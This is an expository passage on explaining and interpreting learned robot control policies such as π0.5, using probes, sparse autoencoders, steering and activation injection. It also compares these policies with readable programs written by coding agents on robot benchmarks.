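Software reconstructed even the training traces from recordings, so nobody can be sure that the people who controlled the arms were thinking of the reasons given in the traces.

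Higher success rates show that the traces help, but a policy can benefit from a trace without acting for the reason stated in it. To test this, engineers could rerun the policy with only the stated cause changed. If they edit the trace to put the bowl on the other side of the shelf and the arm's path doesn't change, the stated cause had no effect on that movement. They should also reword the trace without changing its meaning, which should leave the movement much the same. And they should change the cause while keeping the line "move left", to check whether that line alone determines the movement.

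A trace that passes these tests is a cause of the movement, but like π0.5's subtasks, it does not explain the details of the movement.

### Aims and reasons without the mechanism

Perhaps people don't need to know the mechanism. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) argues that an explanation in terms of something like beliefs and aims is often good enough to judge whether an automated decision was justified, provided it tracks the system's behaviour.

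He bases this on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. Predicting its next move from its circuits would be extremely laborious, even for someone who knows them. But someone who knows the rules and assumes the computer wants to win can rank the 20 or 30 legal moves, expect one of the best four or so, and explain the move once it is made.

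Zerilli also points out that people explain their own decisions this way. He argues that humans, like neural networks, are too complex for anyone to follow their inner workings, yet courts and public offices accept the reasons people give. He names the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and the ethicist David Leslie as critics of explanations that have no more complete and faithful account behind them. He thinks they demand more than many justifications need.

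An account of this kind can be persuasive but false. The explanation "The car saw the cyclist and wanted to avoid a collision" fits Zerilli's first condition and matched every stop in the early tests, but it was wrong about the planner. A driver who believed it might have approached the next cyclist too fast.

Zerilli has a reasonable reply. An account tracks behaviour only if it also predicts what happens when circumstances change, and this one would fail if the car had too little room for emergency braking. One can even say that the account was roughly true of the whole car, since one part of its software detected the cyclist and another stopped the car. On this reply, though, an account in terms of aims is only as good as the range of situations in which it has made correct predictions, and the same is true of a decision tree or a formula.

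Zerilli focuses on people, such as loan applicants, who want to know whether a decision about them was justified, and treats controlling and improving systems as separate goals. For engineers and accident investigators, control and improvement usually come first. Motional's engineers could not learn from the explanation "It wanted to avoid a collision" that the planner lacked inputs for cyclists. A passenger deciding whether to trust the car would need to know that too, at least in outline.

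### Testing for faithfulness

Rival explanations of a policy usually fit the behaviour already observed, so each seems plausible. To tell them apart, one has to find a situation in which they predict different actions, write down the predictions, and then run the policy. Removing the traffic cone was a test of this kind. The equivalent tests are to put the cleaning robot in a larger room and to run the braking robot at 10 m/s on a clear road.

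Randomly chosen situations may never reveal where the network and its restatement differ. If both are small and piecewise linear, a solver can search for an input on which they disagree, as Bastani and colleagues' solver searched for a losing position in Pong. Finding none proves that the restatement is exact over the range searched. For π0.5, engineers can only try selected cases, and the most useful are those where the account implies that a change should or should not affect the robot's behavior.

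If a restatement passes the tests, its output depends on the inputs in the same way as the policy's, at least in the cases tested, but it does not have to describe how the policy works. The exact braking rule, for example, passes every such test, but an engineer cannot tell from it which weight in the network to change.

Testing a claim about how a network works internally requires changing something inside it. In CW-Net, engineers could set "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero for every candidate path, leave the other concepts unchanged, and see whether the car still stops. They know which number to change because the designers named it. In π0.5, researchers first have to find out whether any such quantity exists.

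## Whether the network itself can be opened

Engineers can record and rerun everything that a network such as π0.5 computes, so they can also search it for meaningful quantities. Such quantities should exist, because a policy can't do its job without tracking the things the job depends on. If it reliably lets go of a bowl only when the bowl is over the plate, something inside it must be different once the bowl is there. On the most optimistic view, learned control is opaque only because researchers have not yet found these quantities. Better tools may recover them, as a change of basis recovered distance and speed from the mixed units of the braking policy.

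The tools are also new to robotics. Researchers developed most of them for language models, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) is, by its own account, the first attempt to use them on large robot models. A much bigger study, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026), examined six models in more than 420,000 trial runs. Five of them, including π0.5, were VLAs with 450 million to 7 billion parameters. The sixth, ACT, takes no instructions and served as a control. The main benchmark was LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a can of soup in a basket.

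### Probes

A probe is a small model that predicts a named quantity from a network's activations. A linear probe computes

ŷ = w · h + b,

where h is the list of activations. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to recordings in which they know the true value of y. For the mixed braking units, 2d + v and d + v, a probe with weights 1 and −1 gives the distance d, and one with weights −1 and 2 gives the speed v.

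A probe can show that a network's activations contain some information, but not that the policy uses it. Grant and colleagues trained probes that identified the kind of instruction a VLA had received, such as normal or empty, with over 99% accuracy. Yet when they told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it completed the task in 96.7% of 30 runs. They also trained probes to predict the robot's movements, then removed the activation directions those probes relied on. The robot failed, so the policy depended on something in those directions.

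### Sparse autoencoders

With a probe, researchers have to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder finds candidate quantities without labels. It is a second network that rewrites a list of activations h as a sum of a few features,

ĥ = b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + α_m u_m,

where each u is a fixed direction and each α, which is never negative, is the strength of that feature. In a common version, training minimises

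‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(α₁ + α₂ + … + α_m).

The first term penalises errors and the second penalises heavy use of features. An autoencoder usually has several times as many features as the layer has units, because a layer can represent more quantities than it has units if only a few of those quantities are present at once.

Suppose a layer has two units, and the autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (1.2, 1.6) equal 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, with a penalty of 2.8λ, but they also equal 2 times the third, with a penalty of 2λ. Training therefore favours the explanation with a single feature.

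Someone still has to work out what the feature means, usually by looking at the moments when it is most active and noting what they have in common. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, used a stricter rule. They fixed a list of possible names in advance, such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper closing next". A feature received a name only if the description was true almost every time the feature was active, and the name then had to hold in runs not used to choose it. Some names also held on a task the researchers had kept back. No single unit or random direction passed the test.

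Swann and colleagues earlier concluded that at most one feature in ten was general, and that most features responded to only a few runs or scenes. Ahmed and colleagues think this result depends on the earlier study's method, which averaged all the activations for a camera frame before looking for features.

Grant and colleagues found that averaging can do much more damage than that. The action expert in π0.5 keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 50 actions in a chunk. They trained some autoencoders on each list separately and others on the average of the lists, then ran the robot with the reconstruction in place of the original activations. They did the same with the other VLAs, with these success rates:

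| Model | Original activations | Reconstructed separately | Reconstructed from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

The averaged autoencoders for π0.5 were almost perfect by the standard measure, accounting for more than 95% of the variation, but the robot failed nearly every time. For example, suppose the gripper should stay open for the first 25 actions, coded as 0, and closed for the last 25, coded as 1. An autoencoder can reproduce the average, 0.5, exactly, but writing it back for all 50 actions leaves the gripper half closed throughout. A researcher who checked only the reconstruction error would interpret features that had lost the order of the movement.

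No single method avoids the problem, since X-VLA did better with the average. How researchers put the reconstruction back also matters. When Grant and colleagues added only their edit to the original activations, the collapse disappeared in the three models they tried, which did not include π0.5.

### Steering speed and height

One way to test what a feature or unit means is steering, which means changing activations while a policy runs. Häon and colleagues worked with the feed-forward block, a standard part of each transformer layer, whose output is

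FFN(x) = Σ fᵢ(x) wᵢ.

Here x is the input to the block, fᵢ(x) is the activation of unit i, and wᵢ is a list of numbers fixed by training. Because the networks started out as language models, researchers can calculate which words each wᵢ makes more likely, such as "slow" and "slowly" for some and "up" for others. To steer the policy, Häon and colleagues set fᵢ(x) to a constant for a chosen group of units and left the rest alone.

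They first did this in simulation with OpenVLA, an open-source VLA with 7 billion parameters. On ten long LIBERO tasks, activating "fast" units moved the gripper about 28% further on average than activating "slow" units.

Häon and colleagues then tested π0-FAST, a relative of π0, on a real arm. They trained it on demonstrations that varied in height or speed, without mentioning either in the instructions. Over ten runs, activating six "low" units produced the lowest paths, and activating six "slow" units produced the smallest movements. Activating random units made little difference, and adding words such as "low" to the instruction had less effect than activating the chosen units. But the "high" and "fast" units had almost no effect. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already treat its normal movement as high and fast. If so, those labels could still be correct, but this explanation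 needs a separate test.

The speed result also doesn't show how a whole run at the slower speed would have gone. To compare the versions fairly, the researchers had the arm carry out only the unsteered actions while the software calculated what the steered policies would have done. They also warn that a group of units can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

Ahmed and colleagues later got a clearer result with single features from an autoencoder. They named features in OpenVLA after 14 kinds of motion and held each feature at a high value. For 12 of the 14, the arm then moved as the name implied in at least 92% of steps, up from at most 25%.

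### Injecting one task's activations into another

Steering a single feature can't show whether a robot is looking for the soup or moving to the place where the soup usually stands, because the two nearly always coincide in training. Grant and colleagues tried to separate them by activation injection, which replaces a layer's activations wholesale. They recorded the activations while a policy did task A, then overwrote the activations of the same layers while it did task B:

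H(B, t, ℓ) ← H(A, t, ℓ),

where t is the time step and ℓ is the layer. In π0.5 they overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, for all 50 actions in the chunk and at every step. The network still received the camera images and instruction for task B.

They then compared the direction of the resulting movement with the directions recorded for A and B. The table leaves out near-ties.

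| Model | Runs | Followed task A | Completed task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 0.0% |

When task A's activations were injected, π0.5 almost always repeated task A's movement, even though its cameras showed a different scene. Random numbers of the same size also disrupted the robot, but they didn't make it follow task A more often than chance, so the content of the activations was responsible for the repeated movement. In ACT, the injection changed nothing at the point where the researchers applied it, so that model provides no evidence either way.

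Grant and colleagues conclude that the network holds a "coordinate-bound motor program", a movement tied to fixed positions in the workspace. The 99.6% is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because after the last two layers are overwritten, very little of what the network computes from the new images can reach the output. When Grant and colleagues also reused the random numbers from which π0.5 had started its original movement, the network produced exactly the recorded action. The experiment shows that the late layers contain a complete movement command, but not that the undisturbed network produces that command without using information about where things are.

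The differences between models are also hard to interpret. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's lower rate to the way it interleaves its language and action layers. But in SmolVLA they replaced only part of what each layer passes on, so the injection was weaker. The rates also depend on the measure used. Counting near-ties leaves π0.5 at 99.6% but lowers OpenVLA-OFT to 77.9% and X-VLA to 39.5%.

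### The same test on a physical arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, using two tasks: putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. When they asked for the toy task but injected the activations for stacking, the arm stacked the blocks in 26 of 26 runs. When they swapped the two tasks, it moved the toy in 18 of 26 runs, and in the other eight it reached for the toy first but failed to grip it. The arm never did the wrong task in 49 runs without injection, and did so once in 48 runs when they injected random numbers.

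The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had stood during the recording. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the recorded position, closed its gripper there, usually on nothing, and let go. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order.

Without injection, however, the same policy reached for the object in its new position, so the fixed coordinates belong to the recorded activations. At least in this test, the policy as a whole could find an object that had moved by 10 centimetres or more.

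### When objects are a few centimetres out of place

Tests of policies that nobody has interfered with give better evidence that VLAs replay movements. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO tests a policy on its training tasks, with objects shifted so slightly that people can't see the difference. The LIBERO-PRO benchmark makes larger changes to the objects, their positions, the instruction, the task or the background. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* describes the official procedure as 20 runs on each of ten tasks for each kind of change.

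Models that succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO mostly fail when the objects are in new positions. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero, and π0.5 reached at most 38%. Zhou and colleagues saw the arms reach for where the object had been in training. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the robot grasped at the empty space where it normally stood. When they put a can of soup there instead, the robot picked up the soup.

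This can happen because of how the network is trained. If the bottle stands in almost the same place in every demonstration, "go to the bottle" and "go to this position" call for the same movement, so a network that learns "go to this position" scores just as well. If the bottle is then moved by more than the gripper can tolerate, only "go to the bottle" still works. Grant and colleagues describe a policy that puts soup in a basket. When they moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the robot put the soup on the floor.

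They also found signs of this in undisturbed runs. Changing the object named in the instruction made no clear difference to where π0.5's gripper ended up. On one long task, π0.5 failed from all 25 starting layouts in one range but succeeded from 23 and 20 of the 25 in the two neighbouring ranges, as one would expect if its success depends on particular coordinates.

Other researchers who saw π0.5 fail after objects moved blame its visual system, which they think deteriorates during fine-tuning. Grant and colleagues reply that probes can still read the relevant information with over 99% accuracy. But the probes that reached that accuracy identified the type of instruction, not an object's position. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's movement might be tied to positions relative to the rest of the scene rather than to fixed workspace coordinates. Moving the whole simulated scene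 together would help to distinguish the two, but they did not try it.

### How instructions reach the movement

The injection experiments overwrote the movement at the last moment. To find where the choice of task comes from, Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with filler words and added a single direction to an early layer of π0.5's vision-language network. They had computed this direction by comparing activations under the real instruction with activations under the filler. π0.5 then completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 runs, compared with 139 with the real instruction, 12 with the filler alone and 6 with a random direction of the same size.

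This result is stronger than the 99.6%, because the rest of the network still had to use the camera images to turn the goal into a movement. Versions of the edit also worked in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, but not in OpenVLA-OFT. Every case first required runs with the real instruction in the same scene, so the edits restored goals that the policy could already carry out.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, October 2026) tested π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a later version of GR00T, on smaller changes of wording. The study took 10,000 moments from LIBERO demonstrations and altered the instructions in five ways: using a synonym, a more general word, the opposite direction, an object that wasn't in the scene, or no words at all.

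Their most reliable method was activation patching. They ran the network with the altered instruction, restored the original activations at one layer, and measured how much the error in the predicted movement changed. This requires a separate run for each layer they test, so researchers often use a cheaper estimate,

(a_original − a_altered) · ∇M,

where a stands for the layer's activations and ∇M is the rate at which the error M changes with each of them. The estimate assumes that the effect continues in a straight line. Take a unit that outputs max(0, x), with x at −1. A small change in x has no effect there, so the estimate for raising x to 2 is zero. The output actually rises from 0 to 2.

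The estimates closely followed the true effects for GR00T N1.7, with a correlation of 0.946, but hardly at all for π0.5, where the correlation was 0.089. When the altered instruction reversed a direction, the estimates for some layers of π0.5 had the wrong sign. An engineer who had checked the shortcut only on GR00T N1.7 would therefore have been wrong to trust it on π0.5.

Both models' predictions changed a lot with reversed directions or missing instructions, but much less with general words or absent objects. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that a robot picked up soup when asked for salad dressing. Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration and did not run the robot, so their results show that changing "left" to "right" alters the predicted movement, but not whether the robot would correctly go right.

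### Better performance without an explanation

Researchers can also use activations to improve a policy without knowing what they mean. Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboIRS*, recorded up to ten successful and ten failed runs of each task and trained linear probes to tell them apart. They then used the probe's weights w as a steering direction:

r ← r + sα (‖r‖ / ‖w‖) w,

where r is the list of activations for one action in the chunk, α sets the strength of the push, and s is either +1 or −1.

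The tests used 15 tasks selected from LIBERO-PRO that π0.5 completed some of the time. Steering raised its average success rate from 44.4% to 66.2%, while steering in a random direction left it at 44.0%. On a real robot, steering raised the rate from 18% to 38% on two tasks, removing a memory module and unplugging a USB connector. It also raised the success rate of Cosmos Policy, a robot policy built on a video model, from 35.4% to 55.4% on eight tasks.

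One of these tasks complicates the claim that π0.5 replays fixed movements. After the researchers swapped the positions of some objects, π0.5 often picked up butter instead of soup. Steering raised the share of runs in which it put the soup in the basket from 39% to 90%. A small change to the activations could hardly have supplied the soup's new location, so the network probably already encoded that location but often didn't use it.

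The method's success does not explain what was wrong. Lei and colleagues trained the probe so that w points towards failure, but they chose by trial whether to push along w or against it. In five of the 12 tasks that improved, pushing towards what the probe associated with failure worked better than pushing away from it. They suggest that w stands for some factor that a task can have too much or too little of, but they did not identify it. A direction found for one task also did not always help with another version of the same task. When they transferred one between two soup tasks, the success rate fell to 46%, from 59% without steering.

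Predicting failure doesn't require an explanation either. Ahmed and colleagues built a monitor that uses the named features to raise an alarm while the robot works. For π0.5, it ranked a failing run above a successful one 99.1% of the time. A monitor using the unnamed activations did so 98.8% of the time, but gave about twice as many false alarms. *ActProbe* (2026) predicts failures from the policy's output alone, using the size of the planned movements and their consistency over time. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) describes earlier work by Mahato and Ren, who used a linear method to detect signs of an approaching failure in OpenVLA's activations.

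The names also help diagnose failures. Suppose the gripper closes just short of a bowl. Someone watching can't tell whether the policy estimated the bowl's position wrongly or commanded the gripper to close too soon. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near bowl" is not, Ahmed and colleagues' monitor reports that the command came too soon. An accident investigator could use that report, provided that it is right.

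### Tests that would show the tools scale

"The robot goes to where the object was during training" is a plain explanation that an operator can act on by keeping objects in their usual places. Grant and colleagues found evidence for it inside a network that nobody designed to be readable, which counts against the view that learned control is opaque in principle. Zhou and colleagues reached much the same conclusion by moving objects and watching the robot. Grant and colleagues added the location of the movement commands and the choice of task inside the network, which took about 10,000 hours of computing on data-centre processors and more than 520 autoencoders. Their result covers only one kind of failure and would not explain, for example, why a robot broke a plate that was in its usual place.

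A more convincing test would use a model that nobody had used to develop the tools. Researchers would examine its activations, then write down which tasks will fail when objects are moved, how far the objects can move before that happens, and where the gripper will close. A second team would then run the robot. The predictions should be more accurate than those of people who have only watched videos of the robot, since guessing that it will probably miss is safe for most current VLAs.

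Grant and colleagues predict that moving objects will cause failures, which was already known, and that more varied training data will make a policy harder to override. Injecting into the last two layers is a poor test of the second prediction, because it largely fixes the movement whatever the policy has learned. Injecting into earlier layers, where the new images can still affect the result, would be a fairer test.

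Engineers can test diagnoses in the same way. If a monitor reports that a gripper closed too early, they can rerun the attempt and suppress the "closing next" feature until the gripper reaches the bowl. The robot should then succeed. If the gripper still closes in the wrong place, the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete. Repeating this test on many new failures, in several unfamiliar models, would show whether the named features cause the robot's behavior or only occur alongside it.

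## Whether readable programs can do the work of learned controllers

Engineers are unlikely to replace a learned controller with a readable program that performs much worse. Researchers have compared the two since at least 2014, and which one performed better has often depended on what each could sense and how it was trained.

### State machines against evolved networks

One early comparison comes from swarm robotics, where many simple robots run copies of the same program. In *AutoMoDe* (2014), Francesca presented a method that assembles ready-made behaviours and conditions into a finite state machine. For example, a robot might start in the state "explore" and switch to "stop" with a probability of 0.3 each time it senses a black floor. A search picks the states, transitions and numbers that score best on the task.

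The rival method, EvoStick, uses an evolutionary algorithm to set the parameters of a neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands. The tasks were foraging and gathering in one place. According to *AutoMoDe*, the state machines performed well and appeared robust to the "reality gap", the difference between the simulator and the real world. Later experiments confirmed that such programs lose less performance on real robots than evolved networks do.

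Francesca argues from statistics that a method limited to combining a few fixed parts has less freedom to fit the peculiarities of a simulator. Chocolate, a successor described in *Automatic modular design of robot swarms using behavior trees*, builds controllers from twelve modules and allows at most four states, each with at most four outgoing transitions. *Towards an integrated automatic design process for robot swarms* reports that evolved networks do overfit the conditions in which they evolved.

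If this is right, the state machines did well because the search was restricted, and their readability was a by-product. A network that could only switch between the same twelve modules might transfer equally well. Transfer also depends on the robot. *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms* (2023) compared Chocolate and EvoStick on two kinds of wheeled robot, the e-puck and the Mercator. Chocolate's programs remained satisfactory on both. EvoStick's networks did better on real Mercators than on real e-pucks, although they had done better on e-pucks in simulation.

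### Giving networks the same inputs

Rajabpour and colleagues re-examined four papers that had found programs better than networks at handling unfamiliar situations. When they reran the racing experiment, they found that the reward strongly affected the result. They also suspected that the inputs explained part of the programs' advantage. A program tends to use few quantities, because its language offers few or because each condition tests only one or two, whereas a network usually receives every available quantity and can come to depend on coincidental patterns.

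They tested this with Karel, the simulated grid robot. In the original experiment, the programs could only check the cells next to the robot, while one of the networks received the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues trained a simple network on the same local checks plus the robot's last action, which it needs because a robot going up a staircase and one going down can have identical surroundings. All the policies trained on grids of 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 cells. The table gives their average scores on those grids and on a 100 × 100 grid. A perfect score is 1.

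| Task | Program | Network, whole grid | Network, local checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00, then 1.00 | 1.00, then 0.00 | 1.00, then 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00, then 1.00 | 1.00, then 0.00 | 1.00, then 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81, then 0.21 | 0.32, then 0.01 | 1.00, then 1.00 |
| FourCorners | 0.45, then 0.45 | 0.29, then 0.00 | 1.00, then 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45, then 0.00 | 0.90, then 0.00 | 0.59, then 0.04 |

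With local checks, the network matched or beat the program on every task, though neither could handle Harvester on the large grid. Restricting the inputs was not enough by itself, because a network with built-in memory had the same local view in the original experiment and mostly failed on the large grid, probably because such networks are harder to train.

The parking task gave a less clear result. The policy has to steer a car out of a space between two others, and the test spaces are tighter than the training spaces. The networks' average success rate fell from 86% in training to 18% in testing, while the programs' fell from 26% to 16%. The networks stayed slightly ahead on average, but two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test positions and none of the 15 networks did. The claim that networks generalise as well as programs holds for racing and most of the Karel tasks, provided that training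 succeeds, but remains open for parking.

Rajabpour and colleagues argue that better benchmarks would require something networks struggle to learn, such as keeping a queue of places to visit. They designed a sparse maze, for which a program search driven by a language model produced breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm. This algorithm scored 1.00 on both 20 × 20 and 100 × 100 grids, while a network with a memory scored 0.09 and 0.11. However, the researchers chose the task to favour programs and ran the program search only once. The algorithm also assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells, which no physical robot can do.

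### Robot programs written by coding agents

All these programs received inputs that already had names. A kitchen robot has camera images, and the older synthesis methods could do little with those. Coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise programs with tools, get around the problem by calling other people's vision software. A program for lifting a cube might look like this, in simplified notation:

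```
mask  = pixels that belong to "red cube"
if the mask's score < 0.5: try another camera
grasp = best grasp for the mask
move the gripper to grasp
close the gripper
raise the gripper by 15 cm
```

*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 language models write such programs. The programs could use SAM 3, a neural network that finds the pixels matching a phrase, and a solver that calculates the joint angles for a given gripper position. On seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes and wiping up a spill, the models did best with high-level functions designed by people, and worse as the researchers replaced these with the low-level functions they were built from. Seven of the researchers also wrote programs with the low-level functions. After debugging, these programs worked 88.5% of the time on average. No model matched that rate on its first attempt.

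Fu and colleagues then built CaP-Agent0, which uses several language models while the robot acts. After each program runs, a vision-language model describes what changed in the scene, and the agents write the next program. CaP-Agent0 succeeded in 68.29% of trials, but in only 24% when it had to write one program without revising it.

Some evidence also comes from real robots. Fu and colleagues trained a small coding model by reinforcement learning in simulation, then had it write programs for a physical arm. Over 25 trials each, its programs lifted a cube 84% of the time and stacked one cube on another 76% of the time. Programs written by human experts succeeded 92% and 84% of the time, respectively. The coding model had learned to combine functions that work the same way in simulation and reality, much as AutoMoDe combines fixed modules.

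### How RHO searches

An agent that keeps rewriting its program during the task is slow, and nobody can read the final program beforehand. Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *RHO*, move the rewriting to a training stage. Each candidate is a repository, a folder of Python files with separate parts for interpreting the instruction, locating objects, grasping and placing. The search works like this:

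1. Take a repository R from the current collection and run it in simulation on a small batch B of trials, usually two.
2. Give a coding agent the files, the scores and notes on what went wrong. The agent can edit any file, try out its changes in the simulator, read error messages and ask what changed in the scene.
3. Run the edited repository R′ on the same batch. Discard it unless Σ s(R′) > Σ s(R), where s is the reward for one trial and the sums run over B.
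4. Run the survivors on a larger set of validation trials. A repository stays in the collection as long as it is the best on some trial that no other survivor covers.
5. At the end, deploy the repository with the highest average reward.

Step 4 can keep a program that does well on only some tasks. For example, a version that wipes up spills well but drops cubes may gain the missing skill in a later edit. Elmaaroufi and colleagues found that only a few lines of descent were productive, and the final program came from one of them. They think a search that kept only the best version so far would have missed that program.

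On the seven tasks from *CaP-X*, the final program succeeded in 70.0% of trials without any language model rewriting it. This is slightly better than CaP-Agent0 but well below the 88.5% for programs written by people. The search took about 79 hours and cost an estimated $2,821.

The language model Qwen3.6-27B did worse when it had to use a more rigid program format. Elmaaroufi and colleagues report a success rate of 18.1% when it wrote finite state machines and 35.0% when it could organise the code freely, with only one run of each. Finite state machines are among the easiest program formats to read, and they had worked well for robot swarms.

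### An unequal contest on LIBERO-PRO

Elmaaroufi and colleagues also ran the search on ordinary LIBERO tasks and tested the resulting program on LIBERO-PRO, where VLAs fail because they tend to repeat movements from training. The tests cover three groups of ten tasks. In half of the tests, the objects have swapped positions, and in the other half, the robot is told to do something different in the same scene. RHO's program succeeded in 45.0% of 3,000 trials, while π0.5 averaged 12.83% and OpenVLA 0.0%.

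| Change | Task group | RHO | π0.5 | CaP-Agent0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | object | 12% | 17% | 22% |
| Positions | goal | 51% | 38% | 26% |
| Positions | spatial | 53% | 20% | 12% |
| Instruction | object | 37% | 1% | 18% |
| Instruction | goal | 56% | 0% | 17% |
| Instruction | spatial | 62% | 1% | 14% |

Averaged over the three groups, RHO outperformed π0.5 by about 14 percentage points when objects moved and about 51 points when the instruction changed, so roughly four-fifths of the overall difference came from new instructions. In one group, π0.5 did better than RHO when objects moved.

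The VLAs learned from LIBERO demonstrations. RHO had no demonstrations, but its agents could practise in the LIBERO simulator, with a reward, on 1,290 starting situations. Its program also had depth images, the camera's exact position, and three networks that other researchers had trained on other data: SAM 3, Molmo (which points to objects described in words), and Contact-GraspNet (which proposes grasps). When the instruction named a different object, the program relied on software that could already recognise thousands of objects to find it.

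The result is good evidence that a program with pretrained vision networks handles changed tasks better than a VLA trained on a narrow set of demonstrations, but it doesn't show that the advantage came from the program being readable. A fairer comparison would use a network that received the same object positions and grasp proposals and practised in the same simulator. Given the Karel results, such a network might close much of the gap.

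In *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, Merler, Li and colleagues (2026) gave programs the exact location of every object, so the programs did not need vision. The researchers had coding agents write one program for each of 28 simulated environments, then froze each program and tested it on 100 new arrangements. Hand-engineered planners, available for 16 of the environments, succeeded 47% of the time. Programs by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra succeeded 56%, 82% and 95% of the time. In the environments that both Opus 5 and Astra mastered, Astra's programs took an average of 1.3 milliseconds to choose an action, so speed need not be an obstacle once the objects have been located. Sweeping or pouring many small objects remained mostly unsolved. The study did not compare the programs with a learned policy, but it suggests that vision is a bigger obstacle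 for them than planning.

### When agents may choose their method

*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets coding agents choose whether to steer a robot directly, write a program to control it or train a policy. The exam contains 1,156 simulated tasks on 47 robots, and the results cover 456 of the harder ones. In the Standard setting, an agent can read only the robot's sensors and usually cannot restart, but the simulation pauses while the agent thinks. In the Realtime setting, the simulation keeps running. In the Privileged setting, the agent can read the simulation's exact state and restart without limit.

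| Setting | Tests solved by the best agent, GPT-6 Astra | Most common method in sampled attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34% of 456 | steering directly (61%) |
| Realtime | 31% of 54 | writing a program (97%) |
| Privileged | 77% of 391 | writing a program (82%) |

An agent that steers directly sends a short series of movements, checks the new images and then chooses the next movements. The policy is then the network inside the agent. People can read a log of its commands, but there is no program they could use to predict what the robot will do next time. Agents mostly switched to programs when time did not pause while they computed, presumably because a language model responds too slowly to steer a moving robot.

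Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* that the agent should stay in charge, because the author of a fixed program cannot foresee every uncertain image or failed insertion. On real robot arms, their agent succeeded in at least 80% of trials in seven of eight task configurations, including flipping dice and throwing an object at a target. It wrote short scripts as it worked, which anyone can read afterwards, but the language model decided what each new script should do. Successful trials averaged 11 to 51 minutes, depending on the task, although a faster version more than halved the time on the tasks where Jia and colleagues tried it.

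In soccer, trained policies did better than hand-written controllers. Agents had to control two humanoid robots joint by joint, so they first needed a way to make the robots walk. In one version of the task, they had a graphics processor and a reinforcement learning library. Agents trained a policy in 17 of 20 Standard and Realtime attempts at this version, including all four that won. In the other version, agents wrote the walking movements by hand, and none of their 20 attempts won. GPT-6 Astra won 10–8 with a trained policy and lost 3–13 with a hand-written gait. In the Privileged setting, some agents did win the second version, but only by reusing the opponent's walking network.

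Wang and colleagues caution that the two versions differed in several ways, including an example of training in the instructions, so it is impossible to tell from one task which difference mattered. Still, training is plausibly well suited to walking, because balance depends on many continuous quantities at once and has few natural steps that a programmer could name.

The 34% figure is a poor measure of what programs can do, because the core set mostly leaves out tasks that the weaker GPT-6 Luna had solved, most Standard attempts did not rely on a program, and no VLA was tested on the exam. A separate experiment with Astra is better evidence of what the agents lacked. On the 391 tasks that have both a Standard and a Privileged version, giving Astra the exact state of every object raised its success rate under otherwise Standard conditions from 28% to 45%, and unlimited restarts raised it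 to 53%. RHO's agents could restart freely during training, which may be a large part of why their programs worked.

### What a readable term rests on

Even if a program works well enough to use, its terms may depend on something nobody can read. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could have meaning of their own, beyond what people read into them. He imagined trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unfamiliar symbols. He proposed tying a basic set of symbols to the world through a learned ability to sort sensory input into categories. Other symbols could be built from these, as "zebra" can from "horse" and "stripes". He suggested neural networks as a candidate for learning the basic categories.

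RHO's programs are structured much like this. In such a program, "cup detected" means that a vision network scored some patch of pixels above a threshold. The reader supplies the ordinary meaning of "cup". If the network gives a bowl a high score, "the robot reached out because it detected a cup" describes the code accurately but doesn't explain why a bowl counted as a cup, which is what an investigator most needs to know. Finding out requires examining how the network works internally, with all the difficulties that involves.

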